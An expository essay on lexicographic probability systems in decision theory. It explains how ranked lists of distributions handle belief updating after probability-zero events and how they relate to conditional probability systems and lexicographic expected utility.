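# Lexicographic Probability Systems: Ordered Hypotheses and Belief After Surprises

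## Why Bayes' rule gives no answer after a probability-zero event

A lexicographic probability system is a ranked list of probability distributions over the same set of possibilities. The first distribution describes what a person believes now, and the lower ones describe what she would fall back on if something happened that had probability zero under the first. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. Game theorists took up these lists in the 1980s because players often have to think about moves that they are sure nobody will make. The lists are meant to fill a gap in ordinary probability theory, where Bayes' rule gives no answer after an event with probability zero.

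An observer assigns probability 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails, and therefore probability 0 to the coin landing on its edge. The coin then lands on its edge. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) uses a similar example in which one part of the edge has worn thin. The observer must now judge how probable it is that the coin is standing on the worn part.

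Bayes' rule tells the observer to replace her old probability for a claim A with its conditional probability given the evidence E:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Here E is "the coin is on its edge" and A is "it is on the worn part". Both had probability zero, so the ratio is 0/0. The ratio is meant to be the number x that solves x · P(E) = P(A and E), but every x solves this equation when both probabilities are zero. Dominiak and colleagues call it a surprise when a probability-zero event occurs.

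Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this the zero denominator problem. He points out that the ratio is undefined even when the answer is obvious. For example, the probability that the coin is on its edge, given that it is on its edge, should be 1. Hájek would treat conditional probability as basic and derive ordinary probability from it. This allows an answer about the worn part, but leaves open where that answer would come from.

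### Looking for the missing belief in her bets

Perhaps the observer already had an opinion about the edge, and the formula fails to recover it. Economists usually infer what someone believes from what she would choose, so the next question is whether her choices before the toss reveal that opinion.

Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A state is a complete way things could be, and an event is a set of states. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, "$10 if heads, otherwise nothing" is an act. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) gave axioms for lexicographic probability systems in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*. In that paper, an act instead assigns each state a lottery, meaning a gamble with known odds. This allows acts to be mixed. In every state, a half-and-half mixture of acts f and g gives an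 even chance of f's lottery or g's lottery for that state.

A person maximises expected utility if she ranks acts by the sum

p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + ...

where p is her probability for each state and u measures how much she values what the act f gives her in it.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives a way to find out which of two acts she would prefer if she learned that E had happened, without waiting for E. The acts' outcomes outside E should not matter, so we can change the acts to have the same outcomes there and ask which she prefers today. For the coin, we could offer her a choice between "$10 if it lands on the worn part of the edge" and "$10 if it lands on the rest of the edge". Both pay nothing on heads or tails, so her choice can only reflect what she thinks about the edge.

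This works only if the ranking of two acts that pay the same outside E doesn't depend on what they pay there. Savage assumed this as a postulate. Blume and colleagues derive it from the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two acts with the same third act doesn't change their ranking. Write (f, z) for the act that pays like f inside E and like z outside. Suppose she finds (f, z) at least as good as (g, z), yet strictly prefers (g, w) to (f, w). By independence, she must strictly prefer a half-and-half mixture of (f, z) and (g, w) to a half-and-half mixture of (g, z) and (f, w). But both mixtures are the same act, an even mix of f and g inside E and of z and w outside, and nobody can strictly prefer an act to itself.

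So conditional preference is well defined for every event, but given some events the person is indifferent between all acts. Savage calls these events null, or "virtually impossible". For an expected-utility maximiser, the Savage-null events are exactly the events with probability zero. If two acts f and g agree outside E, the difference between their expected utilities is the sum of p(s)·[u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] over the states s in E, and every term is zero if E has probability zero.

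The observer is therefore indifferent between $10 on the worn part and $10 on the rest of the edge. She is also indifferent between either of these and a million dollars on the whole edge, or nothing at all. Someone with any belief about a coin on its edge, however vague, would prefer the million, so her indifference is a worse problem than bets that fail to determine her opinion. Savage considered a person for whom the whole set of states is null, remarked that such a person doesn't care what happens to him, and excluded the case with a further postulate. That postulate doesn't cover preferences conditional on the coin landing on its edge, where an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent in the same way.

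Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, gives the example of a car manufacturer in the early 2000s that is deciding whether to research battery cars, fuel-cell cars or neither. The firm is virtually certain that neither technology will work. If batteries turn out to work, it can start selling battery cars, or it can pay to explore fuel cells as well. Which is better depends on how likely fuel cells are to work given that batteries do. If the firm gives working batteries probability zero, that conditional probability is undefined. If it also maximises expected utility, it is indifferent beforehand between all plans that differ only in what it does once batteries work, including a plan to shelve the invention.

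### Choosing an act that can only be worse

The same indifference causes a problem even if the coin never lands on its edge. Consider two acts:

| | Coin lands on a face (probability 1) | Coin lands on its edge (probability 0) |
|---|---|---|
| f | $10 | $10 |
| g | $10 | $0 |

Act f weakly dominates g because it is never worse and is better in one state, so there seems to be no reason ever to take g. But both acts have the expected utility of $10, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent and may well take g. Maximising expected utility therefore does not guarantee an admissible choice, which decision theorists define as one that no other available option weakly dominates.

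Expected utility does satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, which sounds almost the same. In Savage's illustration, a businessman would buy a property if the Republican won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrat won, so he buys it. In its strict form, the principle says that an act is strictly better than another overall if it is at least as good given every event in some division of the possibilities and strictly better given one of them. The coin does not meet this last condition, because the edge is null. Her conditional preference given the edge is therefore indifference between f and g, even though only one of them pays the ten dollars. Savage's informal statement of the principle excludes such cases by requiring that the person not regard the event as virtually impossible.

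Blume and colleagues trace both failures to the person's indifference among all acts, given an event to which they assign probability zero. Because of this indifference, no conditional belief can be inferred from the person's preferences, and there is no reason to reject the dominated act.

### Why there is no middle ground

Expected utility does not allow the edge to matter to her just enough to break the tie between f and g but never enough to outweigh anything that happens on heads or tails. The Archimedean axiom rules this out. If she prefers x to y and y to z, the axiom requires some mixture of x and z that is better than y, and another that is worse.

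This is hard to object to when the outcomes are amounts of money. Suppose they are $1,000, $10 and nothing. A 99% chance of the $1,000 is presumably better than $10 for sure, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is presumably worse. If she values money in proportion to its amount, her preference switches when the chance is 1%.

The axiom is more restrictive, however, when applied to the coin. If she prefers "$10 if heads" to "$10 if edge", and "$10 if edge" to nothing, then for some positive number α she must prefer "$10 if edge" to a lottery that gives her "$10 if heads" with chance α and otherwise nothing. This means the edge must be more than α times as probable as heads. So the edge must either have some definite positive probability or be null.

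Blume and colleagues describe a gambler who breaks the axiom when betting on a die that might come to rest on one of its edges. She gives each face probability 1/6, values money in proportion to its amount, and considers the edges only to break ties between bets. The first bet pays $1 if the die shows a two or lands on any edge. The second pays an amount v if it shows a one. At v = $1 the bets tie on the faces, and she takes the first because it also pays on the edges. At any higher v, even $1.01, she takes the second, so no value of v makes her indifferent.

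She ranks a $2 bet on the one above the bet that includes the edges, and ranks that bet above a $1 bet on the one. Suppose she is offered a mixture that gives her the $2 bet with chance α and the $1 bet otherwise. Counting only the faces, the mixture is worth (1 + α)/6 dollars and the bet that includes the edges is worth 1/6. She therefore prefers the mixture for any α above zero, but the axiom requires her to stop preferring it once α is small enough. Her preferences do not seem unreasonable, but no single probability distribution can represent them.

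### Giving everything a little probability

The simplest remedy for both problems is never to assign probability zero. Suppose the observer gives the edge a probability of one in a million, and gives the worn part an eighth of that. The denominator is now positive, and Bayes' rule gives 1/8 for the worn part. The one in a million cancels, so one in a billion would give the same answer. Act f now also beats act g, by a millionth of the difference in utility between $10 and nothing.

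The statistician Dennis Lindley argued for this policy on other grounds. If a hypothesis starts with probability zero, Bayes' rule keeps it there whatever the evidence, so long as the evidence had positive probability. Savage had noted the same fact and treated it as common sense, but Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought such fixed beliefs unreasonably rigid. He proposed that when a quantity has finitely many possible values, each should get positive probability, and suggested the name Cromwell's rule. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, Oliver Cromwell asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" while camped outside Edinburgh in 1650. Lindley exempts matters of logic. Once a careful calculation has settled the millionth digit of π, for example, the other values for that digit can have probability zero.

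Lindley's example is a scientist who is certain that a string of ones and zeros comes from something like a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, this scientist still gives probability 1/2 to a one coming next. Allowing for a biased coin fixes that, but doesn't account for a strictly alternating string, and allowing for alternation still leaves out other patterns. Each model excludes possibilities that the next one allows. Lindley's practical advice was to work with a simple model, keep its probability slightly below one, and be ready to drop it.

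For a coin or a laboratory this seems sensible. Hájek's objection is that learning itself produces zeros. Someone who conditions on the news that a die landed odd must give "even" probability zero, so one application of Bayes' rule puts her in breach of Cromwell's rule. If the news was wrong, she is back at 0/0. A defender can reply that what she really learned was that somebody *reported* an odd number, which leaves "even" with a small positive probability. That is a fair reply, though it means that she can never simply take a fact as given. (With infinitely many states the policy runs into a separate difficulty, since ordinary real-valued probabilities cannot be positive for uncountably many states at once.)

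Blume and colleagues object instead that Cromwell's rule is "too restrictive" for game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, every player makes one definite move. For example, if two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each must keep left or right, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In their companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel require that a player's main belief about the others match what the others actually do. If the other driver is certain to keep left, the matching belief gives "left" probability 1 and "right" probability 0, which Cromwell's rule forbids.

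Deleting the impossible moves from the list of states beforehand does not help either, because which moves count as impossible depends on the equilibrium under study. "Right" has probability zero in one equilibrium and probability one in the other.

How much this matters depends on what the theory is for. Real drivers surely assign a little probability to others driving on the other side of the road, so Cromwell's rule may describe them better. But a theorist who insists on the rule can no longer describe players who are certain of each other's moves and are right. She can describe only players who are almost certain, and she still needs to say what fully certain players would think if someone made an unexpected move.

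### A second distribution underneath the first

A ranked list of distributions lets the theorist give an event probability zero at first and still assign probabilities if it happens. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) explain in *Admissibility in Games* that a player can treat an opponent's strategy as both included and excluded, because she considers it infinitely less likely than others but still possible. For the coin, Dominiak and colleagues give heads and tails 1/2 each in the first distribution. The second covers only the edge, with 7/8 for the sound part and 1/8 for the worn part.

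Someone with this list can turn to the second distribution only after events have contradicted the first, or can consult it in every choice, but only to break ties that the first leaves. Blume and colleagues use the tie-breaking method and contrast it with an earlier equilibrium concept in which players turn to their lower-ranked beliefs only after events have contradicted the higher ones.

Once the coin is standing on its edge, both methods give the worn part probability 1/8, but before the toss they can lead to different choices. A person who keeps the second distribution in reserve is still indifferent between f and g from the table and might take g, while a person who uses it to break ties takes f.

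## Turning to the next hypothesis: the updating rule and its axioms

In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson suggested that a player who sees a move she had ruled out should turn to her "second most likely hypothesis" about the game, and to the one after that if it fails too. Dominiak and colleagues make this into a general rule for changing beliefs, which they call ordered surprises. The person starts with a list of distributions (μ0, μ1, ..., μK). When she learns that an event E has happened, she goes down the list to the first distribution that gives E positive probability, and applies Bayes' rule there:

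P(A | E) = μk(A and E) / μk(E), where k is the lowest number with μk(E) > 0

If μ0 gives E positive probability, this is ordinary Bayesian updating and she never looks at the rest of the list.

### Six ways for a coin to land

In the full version of the coin example there are six states. Besides heads, tails and the two parts of the edge, the coin can come to rest on either of two precisely marked spots, which the observer considers "more impossible" than the edge. Her list has three levels:

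| | Heads | Tails | Sound edge | Worn edge | Spot 1 | Spot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| μ1 | 0 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| μ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

What she believes next depends on what she learns:

| She learns that the coin is on | Its probability under μ0, μ1, μ2 | Level used | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything but tails | 1/2, 1, 1 | μ0 | heads 1 |
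| anything but a face | 0, 1, 1 | μ1 | sound edge 7/8, worn edge 1/8 |
| the worn edge or a marked spot | 0, 1/8, 1 | μ1 | worn edge 1 |
| the sound edge or spot 1 | 0, 7/8, 1/2 | μ1 | sound edge 1 |
| a marked spot | 0, 0, 1 | μ2 | spot 1 1/2, spot 2 1/2 |

The most telling case is "the worn edge or a marked spot", because both μ1 and μ2 allow it. μ1 gave this event a probability of only 1/8, while μ2 gives it probability 1. The rule still uses μ1, and dividing 1/8 by 1/8 makes her certain of the worn edge. It doesn't matter how badly a distribution predicted the evidence, as long as it left the evidence some chance. (The economist Pietro Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing rule does take this into account, and can send her to μ2 instead.)

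Six states make 63 non-empty events. The observer uses μ0 for the 48 that include heads or tails, μ1 for another 12, and μ2 for the remaining three. Without μ2 she would have no updated belief after those three, so the list must give every state positive probability at some level. Dominiak and colleagues call an updating rule complete if it gives an updated belief after every event. Bayes' rule on its own is incomplete whenever the prior gives some state probability zero.

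The observer can also learn in stages. Suppose she hears that the coin is not on a face, and later that it is not on the sound edge either. She first moves to 7/8 and 1/8, and then to certainty about the worn edge, just as she would if she had heard both facts at once. But she has to keep the whole list, not just her latest belief, because she would have needed μ2 if the second message had been that the coin was not on its edge at all.

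### Beliefs given every event

Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Dominiak and colleagues give an example of a "conservative" person who mixes her old belief with the Bayesian update, or with an even spread over the evidence when Bayes' rule is undefined. If she weights the two equally and learns that the coin is on its edge, she gives 1/4 each to heads, tails, the sound edge and the worn edge, so half of her belief is still on outcomes she has just learned did not happen.

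Two conditions exclude this and other oddities. A conditional probability system consists of a probability distribution P(· | E) for every non-empty event E, such that

P(E | E) = 1

P(G | E) = P(G | F) · P(F | E) whenever G lies inside F, F lies inside E and F is not empty

The first condition makes her believe the evidence. The second is the chain rule. If P(F | E) is positive, we can divide by it to get P(G | F) = P(G | E) / P(F | E), which is Bayes' rule applied to her beliefs after E. If P(F | E) is zero, both sides of the chain rule are zero, so it holds for any value of P(G | F).

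The chain rule can restrict P(G | F) even when F has probability zero in one event and the ratio there is 0/0, because the same F can also lie inside other events. Let F be "on the edge" and G "on the worn edge". With all six states as E, F has probability zero and the chain rule puts no restriction on P(G | F). With "not on a face" as E, F has probability 1, so the chain rule requires P(G | F) to equal P(G | E). An observer who gives the worn edge probability 1/8 on hearing that the coin is not on a face can't give it 1/2 on hearing that the coin is on its edge.

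Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces the formal treatment of conditional probability as the basic notion to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. The axioms above are essentially those Alfréd Rényi gave in 1955. According to Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Rényi wanted to make sense of the unbounded measures found in statistics and physics, whose total "probability" is infinite but whose probabilities within a limited region are well behaved. Roger Myerson brought the idea into game theory in 1986.

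Myerson also connected these systems to the policy of giving everything a little probability. In the finite case, as Yang and Brandenburger restate the theorem, we can get every conditional probability system as the limit of a sequence of ordinary distributions that give every state positive probability. For the coin, put weight 1/n on μ1, 1/n² on μ2 and the rest on μ0, for some whole number n above 1. Bayes' rule now works for every event. Given "the worn edge or a marked spot", the probability of the worn edge is

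(1/8n) / (1/8n + 1/n²) = n / (n + 8)

This is 1/2 when n is 8 and about 0.992 when n is 1,000, and it approaches 1, the value the ordered-surprises rule gives, as n grows. For the limit to be 1, the marked spots must become unlikely faster than the edge. If μ1 and μ2 both had weight 1/n, the answer would be 1/9 for every n, and the limit would be a different system in which the edge and the spots share a level.

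### Every conditional probability system comes from a list

On a finite set of states, ordered lists and conditional probability systems describe exactly the same ways of updating, even though a list has a few distributions in a fixed order and a conditional probability system has a separate distribution for each of the coin's 63 events, with no order among them.

Going from a list to a system is the easy direction. Suppose a list gives every state positive probability at some level, and she updates by the ordered-surprises rule. Her new belief gives E probability 1 because it is a Bayesian update on E. For the chain rule, let G lie inside F and F inside E. Any level that gives positive probability to F also gives it to E, so the level she uses for E is the same as the one she uses for F or earlier.

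- If she uses the same level μk for both, the chain rule is a matter of cancelling: μk(G)/μk(E) = [μk(G)/μk(F)] · [μk(F)/μk(E)].
- If she uses an earlier level for E, that level gives F probability zero, and so it gives G probability zero as well. Both sides of the chain rule are then zero.

For the other direction, start with a conditional probability system P on a finite set of states S and build the list as follows.

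1. Let μ0 be P(· | S), her belief before she learns anything.
2. Remove every state to which μ0 gives positive probability, and call what is left S1. If nothing is left, stop.
3. Let μ1 be P(· | S1), remove the states to which it gives positive probability, and call what is left S2.
4. Go on in this way until no states remain.

The procedure must end, because P(· | Sk) gives Sk probability 1 and so at least one state drops out each time.

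It remains to check that this list gives back the system we started with. Take any non-empty event E, and let μk be the first level that gives it positive probability. The earlier levels gave E probability zero, so E contains none of the states removed before step k, which means that E lies inside Sk. For any G inside E, the chain rule then says

P(G | Sk) = P(G | E) · P(E | Sk)

But P(· | Sk) is μk, and μk(E) is positive, so we can divide: P(G | E) = μk(G)/μk(E). This is the ordered-surprises rule.

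For the coin, the procedure removes heads and tails first, then the two parts of the edge, then the two spots, and returns the original three distributions. The levels it produces never overlap, but overlapping lists can give the same updates. Suppose we changed μ1 to give heads 1/2, the sound edge 7/16 and the worn edge 1/16. The observer consults μ1 only when the evidence has already excluded heads, so the remaining probabilities are still in the ratio seven to one. For updating, we can therefore always assume a disjoint list. We can't assume this for someone who uses the lower levels to break ties, because she consults μ1 while heads is still possible.

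The observer needs the lower levels only if the prior gives at least two states probability zero. If the prior gives every state positive probability, it determines all the conditional probabilities. The same is true if it gives exactly one state probability zero, because once only that state remains, the observer must be certain of it.

The equivalence means that anyone who has a belief given every event, and whose beliefs fit together by the chain rule, updates as if she had ranked her hypotheses, even if she never has. This holds even if conditional probability is basic, as Hájek proposes. His proposal left open where the answer of 1/8 about the worn edge would come from, and the theorem doesn't supply it either.

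The argument relies on her having beliefs given the large events S, S1, S2 and so on. Halpern gives an example with four states in which the only possible evidence is that one of two states has occurred. Given states 1 and 3, state 3 is twice as probable as state 1. Given states 2 and 4, state 2 is twice as probable as state 4. States 1 and 2 are equally probable given that one of them has occurred, and so are states 3 and 4. No pair lies inside another, so the system satisfies the chain rule trivially. But no list can produce these beliefs. It would have to put all four states on the same level, with state 3 twice as probable as state 1, hence twice as probable as state 2, and hence four times as probable as state 4, even though states 3 and 4 are equally probable. If she also had to have a belief given all four states together, her beliefs would violate the chain rule.

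### Who proved it first

The equivalence result is much older than the paper by Dominiak and colleagues, although they write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to prove it formally. They credit Kreps and Wilson with suggesting one direction.

Halpern reports that Blume and colleagues stated the result in 1991 without proof, and credits the economist Peter Hammond with a careful proof for the finite case in 1994. Halpern's theorem covers finite spaces where some events are not available as evidence, if the available ones meet certain conditions. He builds the list by the same method of removing states and conditioning on the rest. Dominiak and colleagues mention Hammond only as showing that "some" of the distributions generated in one way can also be generated in the other.

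Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, published two years later, works indirectly, through the odds between pairs of states. The logarithm of the odds is ln 7 for the sound edge against the worn edge, and plus infinity for heads against either. Hammond starts with a disjoint list, converts its conditional probabilities into log odds, and rebuilds a list by grouping together the states whose log odds against each other are finite. This gives back the original list, so two different disjoint lists cannot produce the same system.

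The proof that every system has a list also requires that the comparisons between pairs of states determine all the other conditional probabilities. Battigalli and Veronesi (1996) prove this in a few lines in *A Note on Stochastic Independence without Savage-Null Events*. If one state has probability 1 given the pair, it is on an earlier level than the other, and if its probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the two states share a level. Within a level, the odds between pairs give the ratios of all the probabilities, and these ratios determine the probabilities because they must add up to 1.

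Before Hammond, Spohn proved in *The Representation of Popper Measures* (1986) that such a list exists and is unique for countably additive probabilities. Countable additivity is a condition on infinite collections of events. Every distribution on a finite set meets it, so the finite theorem is a special case of Spohn's. Spohn was improving on a 1976 result by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose lists were not unique.

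Thirty years earlier still, Rényi (1956), in *On Conditional Probability Spaces Generated by a Dimensionally Ordered Set of Measures*, had obtained an ordered family of measures for any system in which the union of two possible pieces of evidence is also possible evidence. These measures can be infinite on some events, so they are not always probability distributions. But on a finite set, where every non-empty event can be evidence, each state has a finite positive value under exactly one measure, so we can turn the measures into probability distributions by keeping only those values and rescaling them to add up to 1 within each measure.

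The finite theorem would have been easy to prove by 1956, and Spohn's proof covered it by 1986. Dominiak and colleagues give a short, direct proof, but their more original contribution is an account of the choices that go with an ordered list of hypotheses.

### Choices after every event

Savage's method of inferring conditional preferences from an agent's current choices fails for null events. Dominiak and colleagues avoid this problem by taking as given a separate ranking of acts for each event E, which describes what the agent would choose after learning E. They impose three axioms on these rankings.

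Under the first axiom, she satisfies the usual conditions for expected utility after every event. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and it obeys independence and the Archimedean axiom. She also always strictly prefers some act to another, unlike the person in Savage's framework who doesn't care what happens once the coin is on its edge. Before the toss, she is still an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

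The second axiom, Consequentialism, requires her, after learning E, to be indifferent between two acts that have the same outcomes in every state of E. The conservative updater violates this. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she would still value "$10 if heads" at $2.50 after learning that the coin is on its edge.

The new axiom, Conditional Consistency, concerns an event E and a smaller event A inside it that is not null for the decision maker once she has learned E. If two acts f and g are both changed to match some third act outside A, she must prefer the changed f to the changed g after learning E exactly when she prefers f to g after learning A.

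If E is the whole set of states, this is the familiar axiom of dynamic consistency. A person who satisfies it can make a plan before the toss and will still want to carry it out afterwards. But dynamic consistency applies only to events that were not null at the start, so she can still change her mind between one surprise and another.

Suppose the observer hears that the coin is not on a face, and can choose between "$10 if it is on the worn edge" and "$2 if it is on the sound edge". She gives the worn edge probability 1/8 and the sound edge 7/8, so the bets are worth $1.25 and $1.75 to her, and she takes the second. She then hears that the coin is on its edge, which she was already sure of, and wants to switch to the first bet. Dynamic consistency allows the switch because both pieces of news had probability zero before the toss, but Conditional Consistency rules it out because "on the edge"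 was not null after "not on a face".

We can see how much more the new axiom demands by counting the numbers needed to describe her beliefs after surprises. Fifteen of the coin's events are surprises. If nothing links the beliefs she forms after them, describing those beliefs takes 17 separate numbers: one for each of the six pairs of null states, two for each of the four triples, and three for all four states together. With Conditional Consistency, we need only the order of the levels and two numbers, the probability of the worn edge given the edge and the probability of spot 1 given the two spots.

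The list follows from the axioms in three steps. First, the expected-utility conditions let us write her ranking after E as a sum over states, with one term for each state, and Consequentialism removes the terms for states outside E. Then we need a single utility function for all the states that she considers possible after E, so that the rest of each term can count as a probability. Finally, consider an event A inside E that is not null given E. Conditional Consistency says that the terms for A must rank acts in the same way before and after she learns A. The probabilities of the states in A must therefore keep the same ratios, which means that

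P(s | A) = P(s | E) / P(A | E)

for every state s in A. This is the chain rule for the case where P(A | E) is positive. When it is zero, the chain rule holds automatically. So her beliefs form a conditional probability system, and the theorem above turns them into a list.

The second step has a gap. Dominiak and colleagues try to derive the single utility function by applying Conditional Consistency to events that contain only one state. This shows that a person's tastes in a given state are the same before and after she learns that she is in it, but it does not connect her tastes in different states. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains, and sunglasses to an umbrella when it is sunny, can satisfy Conditional Consistency, but no single utility function describes her preferences. The standard axioms for expected utility, as Battigalli and Veronesi list them, rule out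 such preferences by requiring a person to rank lotteries in the same way in any two states that are not null. If we require this after every event, the proof works.

Myerson had already given axioms for the same kind of belief, and Battigalli and Veronesi state an equivalent set. These axioms also start from a separate ranking for every event. One of them, Relevance, is the same as Consequentialism. Another, Subjective Substitution, replaces Conditional Consistency. It says that if two events A and B can't both happen, and f is at least as good as g given A and also given B, then f is at least as good as g given "A or B". If f is strictly better given each event, it must also be strictly better given "A or B".

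This is a weak version of the sure-thing principle, because it does not imply that f is strictly better overall when f is strictly better given A but only as good given B. So before the toss, the observer can be indifferent between a safe $10 and an act that pays nothing if the coin lands on its edge, even though she prefers the safe $10 once the coin has landed that way.

### When tastes change with the surprise

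Dominiak and colleagues' axioms produce a list with a utility function for each level, and these functions can differ. Conditional Consistency compares the ranking after E with the ranking after a smaller event that is not null given E. If the agent learns that one of two states on the same level has occurred, both are still possible, so their utilities can be compared. But a state on a lower level is null as long as any state on a higher level is possible, so she never has to weigh an outcome in one against an outcome in the other.

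Suppose the observer values money in proportion to its amount at level μ0, and by its square root at level μ1. Before the toss, a lottery with an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $50 to her. If she learns that the coin is on its edge, the same lottery is worth only $25, since the square root of 25 is half the square root of 100. It seems psychologically plausible that she would become more cautious after a surprise. Her beliefs within each level are still well defined, because she uses that level's utility function to value all the bets that reveal them.

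The three axioms even allow the utility function at μ1 to be the negative of the one at μ0, so that once the coin is on its edge she prefers losing money to gaining it.

To exclude such cases, Dominiak and colleagues offer a further axiom, Risk Independence, which requires her initial ranking of lotteries to stay the same after every event. Utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit, so each uk must equal αk·u0 + βk for some positive αk and some βk. The whole list can then use one utility function. Myerson's axioms, in the form given by Battigalli and Veronesi, already imply this because they require the same ranking of lotteries in every state.

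## Ranking acts level by level: lexicographic expected utility

The ordered-surprises rule brings in the lower levels only after a surprise. Blume and colleagues describe a person who instead uses the whole list in every choice. She works out the expected utility of an act f at each level,

Vk(f) = μk(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + μk(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + ...

and prefers f to g if f has the higher value at the first level where the two differ. If they have the same value at every level, she is indifferent. This rule is lexicographic expected utility.

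Under this rule, the observer with the coin chooses a safe $10 over an act that pays $10 on heads or tails and nothing on the edge. But if the risky act paid $10.01 on heads or tails, she would choose it, however much she would lose on the edge.

### Trade-offs within a state and between states

Dominiak and colleagues took as given a separate ranking of acts for every event. Blume and colleagues need only one, the ranking she has before she learns anything. They assume a finite set of states. Write f ≽ g if she finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g if she strictly prefers it, and f ∼ g if she is indifferent. "Given E" means that we compare the two acts after giving them the same outcomes outside E. The standard theory, due to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, has five axioms:

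1. **Order.** ≽ is complete and transitive, so she can compare any two acts and her comparisons never go round in a circle.
2. **Independence.** If f ≻ g, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h for every act h and every α above 0 and up to 1. The same holds with ∼ in place of ≻.
3. **Nontriviality.** f ≻ g for at least one pair of acts.
4. **Archimedean property.** If f ≻ g ≻ h, there are numbers α < β strictly between 0 and 1 such that βf + (1 − β)h ≻ g ≻ αf + (1 − α)h.
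5. **Non-null state independence.** If neither s nor t is Savage-null, then for any two lotteries p and q, p ≽ q given s exactly when p ≽ q given t. Her taste in lotteries is the same in every state that matters to her.

Blume and colleagues keep the other four and weaken the fourth:

4′. **Conditional Archimedean property.** For every state s, if f ≻ g ≻ h given s, there are numbers α < β strictly between 0 and 1 such that βf + (1 − β)h ≻ g ≻ αf + (1 − α)h given s.

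This is the Archimedean axiom restricted to acts that differ in a single state. If the coin lands on its edge, some chance of $1,000 must still be as good to her as a sure $10. But no axiom now requires her to accept even a tiny loss on heads in return for a gain on the edge, however large. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) repeats the economist Marcel Richter's suspicion that theorists adopted the Archimedean axiom more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way.

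The representation theorem says that a ranking satisfies axioms 1, 2, 3, 4′ and 5 if and only if there are a utility function u and a list (μ0, μ1, ..., μK) such that

f ≽ g exactly when (V0(f), V1(f), ..., VK(f)) ≥L (V0(g), V1(g), ..., VK(g))

The symbol ≥L means dictionary order, so one row of numbers ranks at least as high as another if the two are identical or if it has the larger number in the first place where they differ. The list never needs more levels than there are states. With one level, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If each level contains a single state, she compares what the acts give her in the most likely state, then, if those are equal, in the next most likely, and so on. The economist David Kelsey studied this last rule separately, for people who can rank states by likelihood but cannot assign probabilities to them.

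### No fair price for the edges of a die

Blume and colleagues' gambler with the die has preferences of this kind. There are 26 states: six faces, twelve edges and eight corners. Her first level μ0 gives each face 1/6, and her second level μ1 gives each edge 1/12. Her two bets have these values:

| | Value at μ0 | Value at μ1 |
|---|---|---|
| v dollars if the die shows a one | v/6 | 0 |
| $1 if it shows a two or lands on any edge | 1/6 | 1 |

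The bets tie at the first level only when v = 1, and then the second level separates them, so no v makes her indifferent.

Axiom 4′ doesn't apply to these bets because they differ on the one, the two and all the edges. It does apply to bets that differ only in what she wins on one particular edge. In that case, she prefers a chance α of $2 to a sure dollar when α is above 1/2, and the sure dollar when α is below 1/2, just as an expected-utility maximiser would.

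One might hope to imitate her with a single distribution that gives the edges a tiny total probability ε and shares the rest equally among the faces. The bet on the one is then worth v(1 − ε)/6 and the other bet (1 − ε)/6 + ε, so the bet on the one is better when

ε < (v − 1)/(v + 5)

At v = $1.01 this requires ε to be less than 1/601, and at v = $1.0001 less than 1/60,001. No positive ε works for every v above 1, because the single distribution gives the wrong answer when v is close enough to 1. But for any given v above 1, every small enough ε gives the right answer. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) uses a general version of this fact, taken from George Mailath, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. In the general version, an option that is best under a list beats any option that isn't, once an ordinary prior gives each level little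 enough weight compared with the level before it.

In fact, no way of attaching ordinary numbers to bets can reproduce her ranking, whether or not the numbers are expected utilities. For each amount v, take the bet that pays v on the one, and the same bet with an extra dollar on the edges. She prefers the second, but she prefers any bet that pays more than v on the one to both of them. If numbers represented her preferences, each v would have its own interval between the numbers for its two bets, and intervals for different amounts could not overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, and there are uncountably many amounts v but only countably many fractions, so this is impossible. According to Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a consumer who ranks bundles of goods in dictionary order has no utility function either. (If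 we allow infinitesimal numbers, a numerical representation exists again.)

So far the gambler ignores the corners. Both levels give them probability zero, so they are Savage-null, and she is indifferent between "$1 on any edge" and "$1 on any edge or corner". If a third level μ2 gives each corner probability 1/8, she prefers the second bet. Both bets are worth nothing at μ0 and $1 at μ1, but at μ2 the first is worth nothing and the second is worth $1.

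### How the list follows from the axioms

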